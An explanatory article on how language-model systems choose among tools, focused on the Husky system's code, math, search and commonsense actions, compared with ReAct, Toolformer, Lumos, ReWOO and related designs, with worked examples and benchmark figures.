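# How language models choose among code, math, search and commonsense tools

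## What it means for a language model to choose and use tools

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Tool use means connecting such a model to other programs, such as a calculator, a Python interpreter or a search engine, so that it can hand over work it does badly. Some systems also treat other language models as tools. When a problem takes several steps and several tools are available, a language model usually also picks the tool for each step. *HUSKY* (Kim, Paranjape and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this type, with public code and models and four tools: code, math, search and commonsense.

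### Why models get sums and facts wrong

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, written p(next token | tokens so far). The software that runs the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure has no separate step for doing arithmetic or looking up facts, so any arithmetic ability or knowledge the model has must come from the numerical weights it learned in training.

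A language model's weights hold a rough form of arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced the parts of several models that produce answers to simple sums. They found a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. Each neuron involved responds to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and together the neurons usually give the right answer. Multiplying long numbers is hard because, as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out, carries have to pass from column to column and distant digits affect one another.

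In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, up to three digits by four, and had them write each answer straight away. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% right. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so they tended to be about the right size and would be hard for a user to spot by eye.

Larger models can do harder arithmetic. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), without writing any working, most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even the most capable models can't solve five-digit ones. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight frontier models of the time, including GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models did well on multiplication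 and division only when they could write at length, and they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. Since a strong model can often do arithmetic by itself, the main reasons to use a tool are now that it takes less computation and is more reliable.

Facts are different, because a model cannot work out a fact it does not have. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) pointed to information that changes after training, such as exchange rates or today's date, and to private information, such as a company's list of clients. A model without the fact may still invent a fluent answer, which researchers call a hallucination. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) read 50 failed attempts by Google's PaLM-540B to answer questions that draw on two or more Wikipedia articles. The model had no search tool, and 56% of the failures came from invented facts or reasoning.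 When the same model had access to Wikipedia, they found that none of the 50 failures they read came from such inventions.

### How text sets off a program

A language model outputs only text, so tool use depends on a convention that certain strings count as requests. When ordinary software detects such a string, it pauses the model, runs the requested program and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a test that 400 out of 1,400 participants passed. Just before the percentage, the model writes a request to a calculator for 400 / 1400. The software inserts 0.29, and the model then writes "29%".

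Commercial models work in much the same way, with a stricter format. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, illustrates the exchange with a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The developer's application sends the model the question and a description of a weather tool.
2. The model replies with a request that names the tool and gives "Paris" as the input.
3. The application runs the tool.
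4. The application sends the result, say 25 degrees, back to the model along with the earlier text.
5. The model writes its answer, or makes another request.

*How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives a description of the tool and, later, a result, but never the tool's code, so a vague description can lead to a bad request even when the tool works perfectly.

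### Basic terms

Kim and colleagues wrote questions to test Husky, including this one: on a map where one square inch represents 100 square miles, how much larger is Texas than Washington, to the nearest square inch? The question doesn't include the states' areas, so a solver has to find them before doing the arithmetic. All the examples in the table come from this question.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
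|---|---|---|
| Tool | A program or model that does one kind of work | A search engine |
| Step | One sub-problem, in a sentence, with one tool to handle it | "Find the area of Texas in square miles", by search |
| Action | One type of move that the system can make at a step | Searching the web |
| Action set | The fixed list of actions open to the system at each step | Code, math, search, commonsense |
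| Selector | The model that decides the next step and its tool | The model that asks for a search on Texas |
| Expert model | The model that carries out the steps for one tool | The model that turns the Texas step into a search query |
| Solution history | The text of all earlier steps and their outputs, which the selector reads before choosing again | The Texas step, followed by its output of 268,597 square miles |
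| Trajectory | The full record of one attempt, with every step, tool choice and output | Two searches, a calculation and the answer, 1,972 |

Developers have two main ways to teach a model to choose tools. One is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the behaviour they want. If the examples include many trajectories in which a model looks up missing figures before subtracting, the fine-tuned model becomes more likely to do the same with the map question.

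Reinforcement learning trains a model on tasks rather than on example answers. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. On the map question, an attempt would have to end in 1,972, not 2,000, to score. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models first learned multiplication from examples, only a fraction of which (a tenth in some runs) included the working. After this stage, the models' most likely answers were almost all wrong. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to about 100%. Attempts that included the working tended to succeed, so training on the scores made them the norm.

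### From robot planning to Husky

The idea of solving a problem by choosing from a list of actions is much older than language models. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a program that planned the movements of a robot at Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS represents each action by its precondition, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Before the robot can push a box from m to n, for instance, both must be at m. Afterwards both are at n, and the program deletes the facts that placed them at m. STRIPS looks for an action whose effects would bring the goal closer, makes that action's precondition the new goal, and repeats this until it reaches a goal that is already true. In a technical note on the unfinished program, Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, had suggested that specialised problem-solving programs could serve as actions that a search could chain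 together to solve harder problems, which is close to what people now mean by tool use.

Kim and colleagues call Husky a "modern, LLM-based reformulation" of planners like STRIPS ("LLM" means large language model). The comparison fits only the fixed list of actions and the rule of stopping once the goal is reached. STRIPS could work out a whole plan before the robot moved, because its designers had written down what every action would do. Husky has to carry out each step and read the output before it chooses the next, because nobody can write down in advance what a web search will return.

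MRKL, which AI21 Labs described in May 2022, added a neural network, called a router, that sends each request to a suitable expert module, such as a calculator, a database or a small specialised language model. If no module fits, the request goes to a large general-purpose model. Karpas and colleagues argued that this design makes new abilities easy to add because only the router needs retraining.

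ReAct, from October 2022, added a loop in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and writes another thought. The only actions for factual questions were searching for a Wikipedia page, looking up a phrase on that page and finishing with an answer. The model learned the format from a few worked examples in its prompt. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning but has no tools. ReAct was more accurate at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) and slightly less accurate on questions that required more than one Wikipedia article (27.4% against 29.4%). Combining the two methods gave the best results on both tasks.

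*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game, to worked examples that closely resembled the task, rather than to the alternation of reasoning and action. Small changes to the examples, such as the use of synonyms, hurt performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a planning method. It is a weaker objection to the finding about invented facts, because that finding depended on access to Wikipedia.

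Toolformer, published by Meta researchers in February 2023, added a way for a model to learn where tool calls belong without people labelling examples. A model with 6.7 billion parameters proposed calls at many points in ordinary text, software ran them, and a filter kept only the useful ones. "Useful" has an exact meaning here. Let L⁺ be the model's error in predicting the words that follow when it has seen both the call and its result. Let L⁻ be its error without the result, taking the lower of two values, one with no call at all and one with the call alone. The filter keeps a call only if

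L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set. They then fine-tuned the model on the text with the surviving calls in place. In their tests they allowed at most one call per input, so Toolformer did not chain tools together.

Husky (June 2024) combined a fixed set of actions with a separate expert model for most of its tools. It used the same fine-tuned selector for numerical, tabular and factual questions.

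### Whether, which and with what input

Using a tool involves three decisions: whether to call one, which one to call, and what input to give it. By default, OpenAI's models make all three, but developers can make some of them instead. If a developer sets tool choice to "required", the model must call a tool but still chooses which one. If the developer forces a particular function, the model only writes the input. The setting "none" prevents the model from calling any tool.

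A model can call tools too rarely or too often. If it skips a needed search, it may invent a fact. A needless call wastes time, and Anthropic advises developers against tools for summaries, translation and general-knowledge questions that the model can answer from its training. Researchers have often had to adjust the balance by hand. Schick and colleagues wanted Toolformer to use its tools more, so they let it start a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens. In one version of their system, Yao and colleagues tested the model's confidence by having it answer the same question 21 times without tools. It turned to Wikipedia if no answer won at least half of the votes.

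The choice of tool can be easy. On a test of filling in missing facts, Toolformer picked its question-answering tool 98.1% of the time, although the researchers had switched off Wikipedia search, the closest alternative. The choice is less clear when tools overlap. Either code or a model that reasons through the mathematics could do the subtraction in the map question, and both could return 1,972, so a debatable choice of tool does not always lead to a wrong answer.

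The input gets less attention, but a bad one can make a tool call fail even when the other two decisions were good. Karpas and colleagues trained a model to extract the numbers and the operation from a question and pass them to a calculator. Since the calculator made no mistakes, every wrong answer came from a wrong input. After training only on one-digit sums, the system added numbers of up to nine digits perfectly, whereas GPT-3 without a calculator got 25.5% of four-digit additions right. But when the training questions used digits and the test questions spelled the numbers out as words, the system's accuracy fell to 15.6%. Search has the same weakness. Of the ReAct failures that Yao and colleagues examined, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

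Systems divide these decisions differently. In Toolformer, one model makes all three as it writes. In Husky, the selector names the step and the tool, and for code and search an expert model then writes the program or the query. Husky does not decide separately whether to use an outside program. It uses none when the selector chooses math or commonsense, two of its four actions, because language models answer those steps directly.

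## Choosing the set of actions

A system like Husky can solve only the kinds of problem that its predefined list of actions covers. If the list is long, or if two of its actions do the same work, the selector has more chances to choose wrongly.

### Husky's four tools and its finish action

At each step, Husky's selector reads the question, the solution history and instructions. The instructions describe the four tools and a fifth option, "finish", which ends the attempt. The table gives Kim and colleagues' rules for choosing among them, with an example of each from their paper.

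| Action | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Calculations with fractions, decimals or numbers of at least 100; counting or averaging long lists; anything involving dates | Counting the months between 1 July and 18 November 1916 |
| Math | Solving math questions, writing or rearranging equations, working through cases, picking out the conditions in a question | Finding a triangle's area from its base and height |
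| Search | Specific facts about subjects such as history, sport, geography, medicine and science | Finding how many championships the New York Yankees have won |
| Commonsense | Simple steps, such as comparing two numbers or recalling a widely known fact | Finding the day with the lowest ticket sales in a table |
| Finish | The solution history already contains the answer | Returning 1,972 in the map question |

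The selector learned to choose from trajectories that GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 worked from different instructions, which offered it only some of the tools, depending on the type of question:

- For math questions, it could use code or math.
- For questions about tables, it could use code or commonsense.
- For factual questions, it could use search, code or commonsense.
- For questions that mix facts with calculation, it could use all four.

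The instructions for mixed questions also limit math to steps where the question and the solution history already contain all the necessary information, and limit search to information that the question lacks and the model does not know.

The instructions assign table lookups to commonsense. In one example about a company's accounts, two commonsense steps read $1,733 million and $2,655 million from a table, and a code step then calculates the smaller figure as 65.27% of the larger. For pure math questions, GPT-4 had no written rule for choosing between code and math, only worked examples to imitate.

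### Steps that fit more than one action

Those worked examples are inconsistent about whether simple arithmetic goes to math or code. In one, a math step adds 1 and 6 to count pairs of marbles. In another, a code step adds 3 and −3, the coordinates of a point. GPT-4 also used code to subtract 9 from 42 in a question about an American football game. Under the selector's written rules, all three calculations would go to math, because none involves a fraction, a decimal or a number of at least 100. A model trained on such examples is likely to learn this inconsistency along with the rules.

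Husky's own choices depart from the rules too. In one test question, a scientist needs to know how much zinc to add to 10 kg of aluminium so that the mixture melts halfway between the two metals' melting points. Husky used the math tool to average the melting points, 660 and 419.5, although the rules assign decimals to code. It correctly got 539.75, but the choice of tool would matter more for a long multiplication.

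A suitable action does not guarantee a correct step. In another example, Husky had to find the sum of all integers x for which |x| + 1 > 7 and |x + 1| ≤ 7. It used math to solve the inequalities, math again to list the integers, and code to add them, all of which fits the rules. But the math steps kept every integer from −8 to 6, when only −8 and −7 meet both conditions. The final answer, −15, was correct by luck, because the extra integers, −6 to 6, add up to zero.

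The line between search and commonsense is harder to draw. In the zinc question, Husky searched for both melting points. The rules support this because they list science among the subjects for search, but they also allow commonsense for widely known facts, and the melting point of aluminium is arguably one. GPT-4's instructions base the choice on what the model itself knows. This is a sensible test, but GPT-4 may know facts that a much smaller model does not, so a small system that imitates GPT-4's choices could learn to skip searches it needs.

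Search is usually the safer choice for an exact figure, because a wrong figure makes every later step wrong. But a search can also fail. In one worked example, a query about the studio that distributed the film *The Game* returned only a plot summary, and the next step had to repeat the search with a clearer query.

The commonsense action also overlaps with the finish action. In one worked example, the question is which film starred Morgan Freeman, Robert De Niro and the producer of *Flatliners*. A search finds *Last Vegas*, and a commonsense step then restates the title as the answer, adding no information, before the finish step.

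### Commonsense as the action that uses no outside tool

Husky's commonsense tool covers more than the everyday knowledge its name suggests. Kim and colleagues describe the model behind it as a general-purpose reasoner for any case that the other three tools do not handle. They gave this model no special training so that they could extend it easily. To add a new operation, such as looking up a value in a table, they put a worked example in its prompt.

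Commonsense covers reading a table, recalling a fact and making a judgement. These tasks have little in common except that a language model does them without an outside program, so "answer directly" would be a more accurate name. Math steps also use no outside program, which means that choosing between math and commonsense is choosing between two language models.

A residual category such as commonsense ensures that every step fits somewhere, but its label carries little information. If commonsense steps often fail, a developer has to read them to find out whether the model is misreading tables or misremembering facts.

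*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which proposes a general framework for describing systems of this kind, divides actions differently. External actions deal with the world outside the system, for example by controlling a robot, talking to a person or using a website. Internal actions work only on the system's own memory, and the framework has three types:

- Retrieval reads from long-term memory.
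- Reasoning uses the language model to produce new information from working memory, which holds what the system needs for its current decision.
- Learning writes to long-term memory.

In these terms, Husky's math and commonsense actions are internal reasoning, and its working memory consists of the question and the solution history. Search is external. Code could be either, depending on whether it runs in the system's own virtual environment or on an outside machine, because the framework classifies such cases partly by how much control the system has. Wikipedia, for example, is external because other people can change it, but a private offline copy that only the system can edit would count as internal memory. Finish is best seen as external, since the framework treats submitting a solution as the only external action of Tree of Thoughts, a system that compares many lines of reasoning before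 it answers.

This division treats whether a step reaches outside the system separately from what kind of thinking the step requires, while Husky's list combines the two. The first matters for safety because an external action can do damage, such as deleting files. Husky's list also lacks a learning action. Husky starts each question with an empty solution history, so it cannot reuse a fact it found for an earlier question.

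### What makes a good set

A good set of actions covers the problems the system will face, has little overlap between actions, is short, and works for every type of task. These aims conflict with one another, and researchers have tested some of them more than others.

The most basic requirement is that the actions cover the tasks, because a system cannot make up for a missing action by choosing well. Husky has no action for looking at an image or opening a PDF file. Kim and colleagues left out tests that call for a wide range of tools, such as PDF readers. MultimodalQA includes questions about images, but they took only 362 questions that combine text and tables. Their results therefore support the four actions for numerical, tabular and factual questions, but provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

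They also did not report how Husky performs without one of its actions, which would be the most direct test of whether it needs all four. The closest evidence is a comparison between Husky and the model they built its math expert from, which worked alone and wrote out its reasoning. On multiplication and division problems from a Google DeepMind collection, Husky got 86.8% right and the math model got 64.1%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the math model did better, with 83.2% against Husky's 77.9%. Code probably explains part of Husky's advantage in multiplication and division, but splitting problems into steps may also have helped. Kim and colleagues suspect that the math model did well on GSM8K because its original training made extensive use of that test's training questions.

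Overlap makes the selector's training examples less consistent, as the small sums did. But if Husky had code and not math, it would have to write a program even for steps that are awkward to express as one, such as arguing through several cases. Overlap can also give Husky another action to try when one fails.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* argues that systems with more actions face harder decisions and tend to need more hand-written rules for making them, so designers might prefer the smallest set of actions that can solve the task. This advice comes from comparing designs rather than from an experiment. However, one system the paper describes, SayCan, controls a robot in a kitchen with 551 actions, such as "find the apple" and "go to the table". It chooses by scoring every action, combining a language model's judgement with a value learned in training.

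A short list of actions also leaves more work to other parts of the system. Husky needs only one search action because each step specifies what to find and an expert model then writes the query. SayCan's list has a separate entry for every object, so its robot needs no such model to interpret "find the apple".

If all tasks share one set of actions, nobody has to sort the questions by type before the system starts. However, the selector may choose an action that makes no sense for the question, such as a web search in the middle of an algebra problem. Kim and colleagues compared their shared selector, trained on all types of question, with selectors each trained on one type. The table gives the percentage of questions that Husky answered correctly with each selector.

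| Test | Type of question | Specialised selector | Shared selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind Mathematics | Numerical | 58.1 | 58.2 |
| MathQA | Numerical | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| TAT-QA | Tabular | 44.9 | 42.2 |
| MultimodalQA | Tabular | 40.1 | 46.7 |
| Bamboogle | Factual | 55.2 | 54.4 |
| HotpotQA | Factual | 34.1 | 32.7 |

The shared selector did better on three tests and worse on three, and the difference was large only on MultimodalQA. The specialised selectors had in effect learned to choose from shorter lists, because GPT-4's instructions had offered fewer tools for each type of question. The results therefore suggest that choosing from all four actions lowers accuracy only slightly. However, the shared selector also had more training examples, which could have hidden some of the loss.

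### Lumos: a different set for each type of task

Yin, Brahman and colleagues (2023) made the opposite choice in *Agent LUMOS*, giving their open system, Lumos, a separate list of actions for each of four types of task.

| Type of task | Actions |
|---|---|
| Question answering | Look up a person or thing; find relevant paragraphs; answer from a given text; calculate |
| Web | Click; type; select an option |
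| Math | Calculate; set up an equation; solve an equation; define a variable; solve an inequality; write code; count the items in a list |
| Questions about images | Answer from a given text; answer from an image |

The lists contain 14 different actions, since two appear twice. Most are much narrower than Husky's. Lumos takes seven actions to decide whether Lowell Sherman or Jonathan Kaplan lived longer. It looks up Sherman, finds the relevant paragraphs and uses them to answer how long he lived. It does the same for Kaplan, then compares the two numbers with the calculator. Under Husky's rules, the same question would take two searches and a commonsense step.

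Narrow actions are easier to carry out because each is close to a command that a program can run, but they make the plan longer. Lumos deals with this by splitting the selector's work between two models. A planning model writes a subgoal in ordinary language, such as finding out how long Sherman lived, and a second model turns it into one or more actions.

Yin and colleagues tested whether this grouping helps by training a version in which every subgoal matched exactly one action. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 63.3% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and from 45.9% to 44.3% on HotpotQA. The differences are small, but they suggest that planning in larger steps helps, and Husky is designed to plan this way by using broad actions.

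Lumos includes a description of the available actions in the second model's input, so the same model can work with different lists. Yin and colleagues compared a single version trained on all four types of task with versions trained on one type each. The single version did slightly better on web tasks (31.9% against 31.3%) and on both sets of factual questions. It did about as well on images and slightly worse on math, scoring 50.5% on GSM8K against 51.9%. Like the comparison of Husky's selectors, this suggests that a model can learn several kinds of work without losing much skill at any of them.

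A drawback of Lumos's design is that someone has to know the type of task to supply the right list. A question that crosses types may also need an action that isn't on the supplied list. For instance, the list for question answering has a calculator but no way to solve an equation, which the zinc question requires after the two lookups.

Another weakness of Lumos's math list is that all seven entries are formal operations, so none lets a model reason through a problem in words. When Kim and colleagues ran Lumos with Husky's expert models, it scored 54.9% on GSM8K, compared with Husky's 77.9%. They credit Husky's lead on numerical questions to its effective use of the math expert. Lumos may have had fewer chances to use that expert, but the two systems also learned from different training examples, so the gap can't be attributed to the action sets alone.

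### Code as the only action

CodeAct, a system from 2024, instead has just one action, writing and running code. A search engine or any other tool becomes a function that the model's program can call. In the map question, a single program could look up the areas of Texas and Washington, subtract one from the other and divide by 100, which takes Husky three steps. The difference grows when a task repeats the same operation, since one program could loop through all fifty states and look up each area.

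The choice of tool doesn't disappear in such a system. The model makes it while writing the program, by deciding which functions to call.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning*, use code in a different way, to create new actions. They argue that a fixed list often matches badly with the way a language model plans. Asked to make a cocktail, a model naturally thinks of gathering the ingredients and mixing them, but a robot's list may contain only small movements, such as grabbing a bottle. Their system, LearnAct, builds larger actions out of the small ones in four stages:

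1. A language model writes new actions as Python functions, with instructions for using them.
2. The system tries to solve a few training tasks with the enlarged list.
3. The language model looks at an action that failed and either rewrites the functions or adds a note on how to use them. It produces several alternative revisions.
4. The system tests each revision on the training tasks and keeps the one with the highest score, which is the share of tasks solved plus the share of steps that ran successfully.

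The system repeats the last three stages until every training task succeeds without errors or it reaches a limit. In AlfWorld, a text game of household tasks, LearnAct performed 32% better than ReAct combined with Reflexion, a method in which a model writes notes on its failures before trying again. Zhao and colleagues tested LearnAct on household and robot-planning tasks, where the same sequences of movements recur often. Factual questions offer less to reuse, so the result may not carry over to the kind of work Husky does. LearnAct creates and revises actions only during training, so its list is fixed by the time of the test.

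Code has disadvantages as the only action. To use a number from a search result, the model must write code that extracts it from text the model has not yet seen. Husky avoids this problem by having a language model turn each search result into a sentence before the selector chooses again. A model that writes code can also print the result and read it before writing the next program, but it then saves fewer steps.

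Code also makes a system harder to restrict. A list of actions limits what a system can do, but a general programming language removes most of that limit. Designers then have to block dangerous operations one by one. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* gives the example of removing Python's operating-system commands, and describes such measures as typically specific to one task. Husky has the same problem whenever it chooses code, so its list of four actions is less restrictive than it looks.

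### Built-in tools in current models

Search and code, two of Husky's four actions, are still separate tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer web search and code execution as built-in tools for their models. They also offer tools that let a model operate a computer by clicking and typing, which are closer to Lumos's web actions than to anything in Husky.

Math and commonsense are no longer separate tools, and the main model now does this work itself while writing its answer. Models have improved enough at math to make this practical, and it fits Anthropic's advice against needless tool calls. The finish action is also gone, since a model now ends an attempt by replying without requesting another tool.

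## How a question is solved, one action at a time

Husky solves a question in rounds, adding one step and its output to the solution history each time until it has an answer.

### The loop

Kim and colleagues set out the procedure as an algorithm of 21 lines. It starts with a question and an empty solution history, and a round goes as follows:

1. The selector reads the question and the history. It writes a special token that names a tool, then a step in words, such as "Find the area of Texas in square miles".
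2. If the token is the one for "finish", the text after it contains the answer and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, the software uses the token to find the right expert model, and gives that model the question, the history and the step.
4. A math or commonsense model writes the output of the step directly. A code or search expert writes a program or a query, which the software sends to Python or Google. Another model, the rewriter, then turns the raw result into a sentence.
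5. The software adds the step and its output to the history.

The loop also stops after ten rounds, with or without an answer.

The printed algorithm contains a small mistake. Its second line stops the loop as soon as the selector chooses "finish", but the line that extracts the answer is inside the loop, so it never runs. A working program has to extract the answer after the loop. The algorithm also lacks a rule for questions that use up all ten rounds, which a working program needs.

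The models do not all see the same text:

| Model | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | Question, history | A tool and a step, or the answer |
| Code expert | Question, history, step | A Python program |
| Math expert | Question, history, step | A worked solution |
| Search expert | Question, history, step | A search query |
| Commonsense model | Question, history, step | The output of the step |
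| Rewriter, after code | Question, step, program, program's output | A sentence |
| Rewriter, after search | Step, search result | A sentence |

The commonsense model and the rewriter are the same model with different prompts. After a search, its input includes neither the question nor the history. The search result is also short, because the software takes only the text in Google's answer box or, if there is no answer box, the title and snippet of the top result.

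The history contains only the steps and the finished sentences. Leaving out the programs, the queries and the raw search results keeps it short, but the selector therefore cannot compare a sentence with the search result it is based on.

### The map question in full

Husky takes four rounds to answer the map question, in which one square inch represents 100 square miles:

| Round | Selector's choice | Raw result | Output added to the history |
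|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: find the area of Texas | 268,597 square miles | The area of Texas is 268,597 square miles |
| 2 | Search: find the area of Washington | 71,362 square miles | The area of Washington is 71,362 square miles |
| 3 | Code: compute the difference on the map | 1972 | Texas will be 1,972 square inches larger |
| 4 | Finish: 1,972 | | |

The calculation in round 3 is

(268,597 − 71,362) / 100 = 197,235 / 100 = 1,972.35,

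which rounds to 1,972.

This takes ten calls to language models: four to the selector, three to experts (two queries and a program) and three to the rewriter. It also takes two Google searches and one run of Python. A program that followed the printed algorithm exactly would make seven selector calls instead of four, because the algorithm calls the selector once to test whether to stop and, if not, again to get the step.

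### How a wrong search result reaches the answer

Suppose that the second search had returned the area of the District of Columbia, which is about 68 square miles. The step asks for the area of "Washington" without saying which one. The rewriter does not see the question, so it has no way of knowing that the comparison is with Texas, and it could easily write that the area of Washington is 68 square miles. Everything after that would work as intended. The program would calculate

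(268,597 − 68) / 100 = 2,685.29,

and Husky would return 2,685, which is 36% too high.

The selector and the code expert might detect the problem, since both receive the question and the figure of 68. But their instructions don't include checking whether earlier outputs are plausible, and the selector's instructions forbid writing a step already in the history.

Husky has a better chance of recovering when a failure is visible. In the example about *The Game*, the rewriter wrote that the result did not name the studio, and the search was then repeated. Husky also recovered in the *Last Vegas* example. The first search returned three producers of *Flatliners*, and GPT-4 looked for a film starring one of them, Rick Bieber. The rewriter wrote that the result did not mention Bieber, so the next step tried Michael Douglas and found the film. In both cases, the history contained a sentence describing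 the problem. When a fluent sentence states the wrong area, the history has no such description of the error.

The Washington error would be less likely if the selector wrote "Washington State" in the step, or if the rewriter received the question after a search, as it already does after code.

### How errors build up

A longer solution has more places to go wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple estimate. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting t steps right in a row is

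pᵗ.

If each of the ten model calls in the map question were 99% reliable, all ten would succeed about 90% of the time. At 95% each, the figure would be 60%. Rearranging the formula gives the number of steps, H, at which the chance of a flawless run falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Small gains in reliability make much longer tasks possible. For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), a model that is 90% reliable at each step can manage about 7 steps, and one that is 99% reliable can manage about 69.

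The estimate assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. It also assumes that p is the same at every step and that the model never corrects itself. None of these assumptions is quite true of Husky, whose searches are probably less reliable than its subtractions and which sometimes repeats a failed search. An exact formula multiplies the chances of getting each step right given that all the earlier ones were right, and it doesn't require independence.

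Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

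They then replaced the models' earlier answers with a record that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the more often the models made a new mistake at turn 100. Making the models larger did not fix this. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer avoided the problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

This effect begins only after the first error, so it reduces the chance of recovering from a mistake but not the chance of a flawless run. Husky's selector might be vulnerable because it writes each step without reasoning first, although a history of three or four steps contains far less bad text than one of a hundred turns.

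### Several steps or one chain of reasoning

Splitting a problem up gives each model a simpler task and lets some steps go to an exact tool. It adds handovers between models, but the steps themselves are not extra work, because a model that reasons in one go needs the same intermediate results. *LEAD* (2026) studied long sequences of simple steps without tools and found that breaking the task into parts was necessary for stable performance.

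DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, the model behind Husky's math expert, answered in one uninterrupted chain of reasoning, so comparing it with Husky bears on this trade-off. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of Husky, whose selectors they trained from Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ten sets of questions not used to train Husky. The first five sets come from Google DeepMind Mathematics and the other five from MathQA.

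| Subtask | Questions | One chain | Husky, Llama 2 7B | Husky, Llama 2 13B | Husky, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1,679 | 39.6 | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.7 |
| Basic math | 300 | 44.3 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 |
| Calculus | 269 | 28.3 | 44.6 | 44.2 | 46.5 |
| Multiplication and division | 446 | 64.1 | 86.8 | 78.0 | 83.9 |
| Number theory | 1,034 | 44.4 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 47.2 |
| Gain | 391 | 55.5 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 58.6 |
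| General | 777 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| Geometry | 117 | 57.3 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 49.6 |
| Physics | 488 | 51.2 | 45.9 | 51.0 | 47.3 |
| Probability | 301 | 45.2 | 44.9 | 39.5 | 45.9 |
| **Subtasks on which Husky did better** | | | **6** | **7** | **8** |

Kim and colleagues write that eight of the ten subtasks benefit from solving in steps. That is true for the Llama 3 version, and also if a subtask counts when at least one version improves on the single chain. Of the Llama 2 versions, one gained on only six subtasks and the other on seven. Two of the Llama 3 version's eight gains are tiny, at four more correct answers in the general set and two more in probability.

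On the DeepMind questions, every version of Husky scored higher than the single chain, by between 3 and 24 percentage points. On MathQA, the largest gain was about 3 points, and all three versions scored lower than the single chain on geometry and physics. On MATH, a set of competition problems that Husky did train on, the single chain was level with the Llama 3 version and slightly ahead of the other two versions.

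Husky could also run Python, so these results support the whole system more than working in steps. To isolate the effect of the steps, researchers would have to give the single chain Python too, or take code away from Husky.

### Planning all the steps first

Husky chooses each step after reading the last result, but a system can also plan everything in advance if it leaves blanks for the results. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, have a model called the planner write all the steps at once, with a numbered placeholder for each result. A plan for the map question might be:

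1. #E1 = Google[area of Texas in square miles]
2. #E2 = Google[area of Washington State in square miles]
3. #E3 = Calculator[(#E1 − #E2) / 100]

The software runs the tools and fills in the placeholders. A third component, the solver, then reads the question, the plan and all the results, and writes the answer.

The main advantage is cost. A stepwise system like ReAct sends its instructions, examples and accumulated results to the model again at every step. Let c be the number of tokens in the question, instructions and examples, and suppose that each of k steps adds m tokens. In simplified form, the formulas that Xu and colleagues give for the total input are

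stepwise: ck + mk(k − 1)/2

planned first: at most 2c + mk.

With c = 1,000 and m = 100, a four-step solution takes 4,600 tokens stepwise and at most 2,400 with a plan. An eight-step solution takes 10,800 tokens stepwise and at most 2,800 with a plan.

When Xu and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used an average of 1,986 tokens per HotpotQA question and ReAct used 9,795. ReWOO was also slightly more accurate, at 42.4% against 40.8%. Across six public benchmarks, it used 64% fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 4.4 percentage points, but their scores for the individual benchmarks give an average gain of 2.6.

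*Chameleon* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) plans in less detail, with GPT-4 writing only a sequence of tool names. For example, the plan for identifying the persuasive appeal in an advertisement is to detect the text in the image, retrieve background knowledge, write a solution and extract the answer. Each tool reads the question and the stored results from earlier tools, then updates them for the next tool.

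The designs differ most when a step fails:

- In Husky, the selector reads the output of the failed step and can add another step, within the limit of ten rounds.
- In ReWOO, the plan continues, and later steps receive whatever the failed tool returned. The solver is the last safeguard. Telling it to use the results "with caution" improved accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute partly to its ability to make up for earlier failures.
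- In Chameleon, the tools also run in the planned order to the end. A plan can include a tool that checks a program for errors before another tool runs it, but the planner does not get a second turn.

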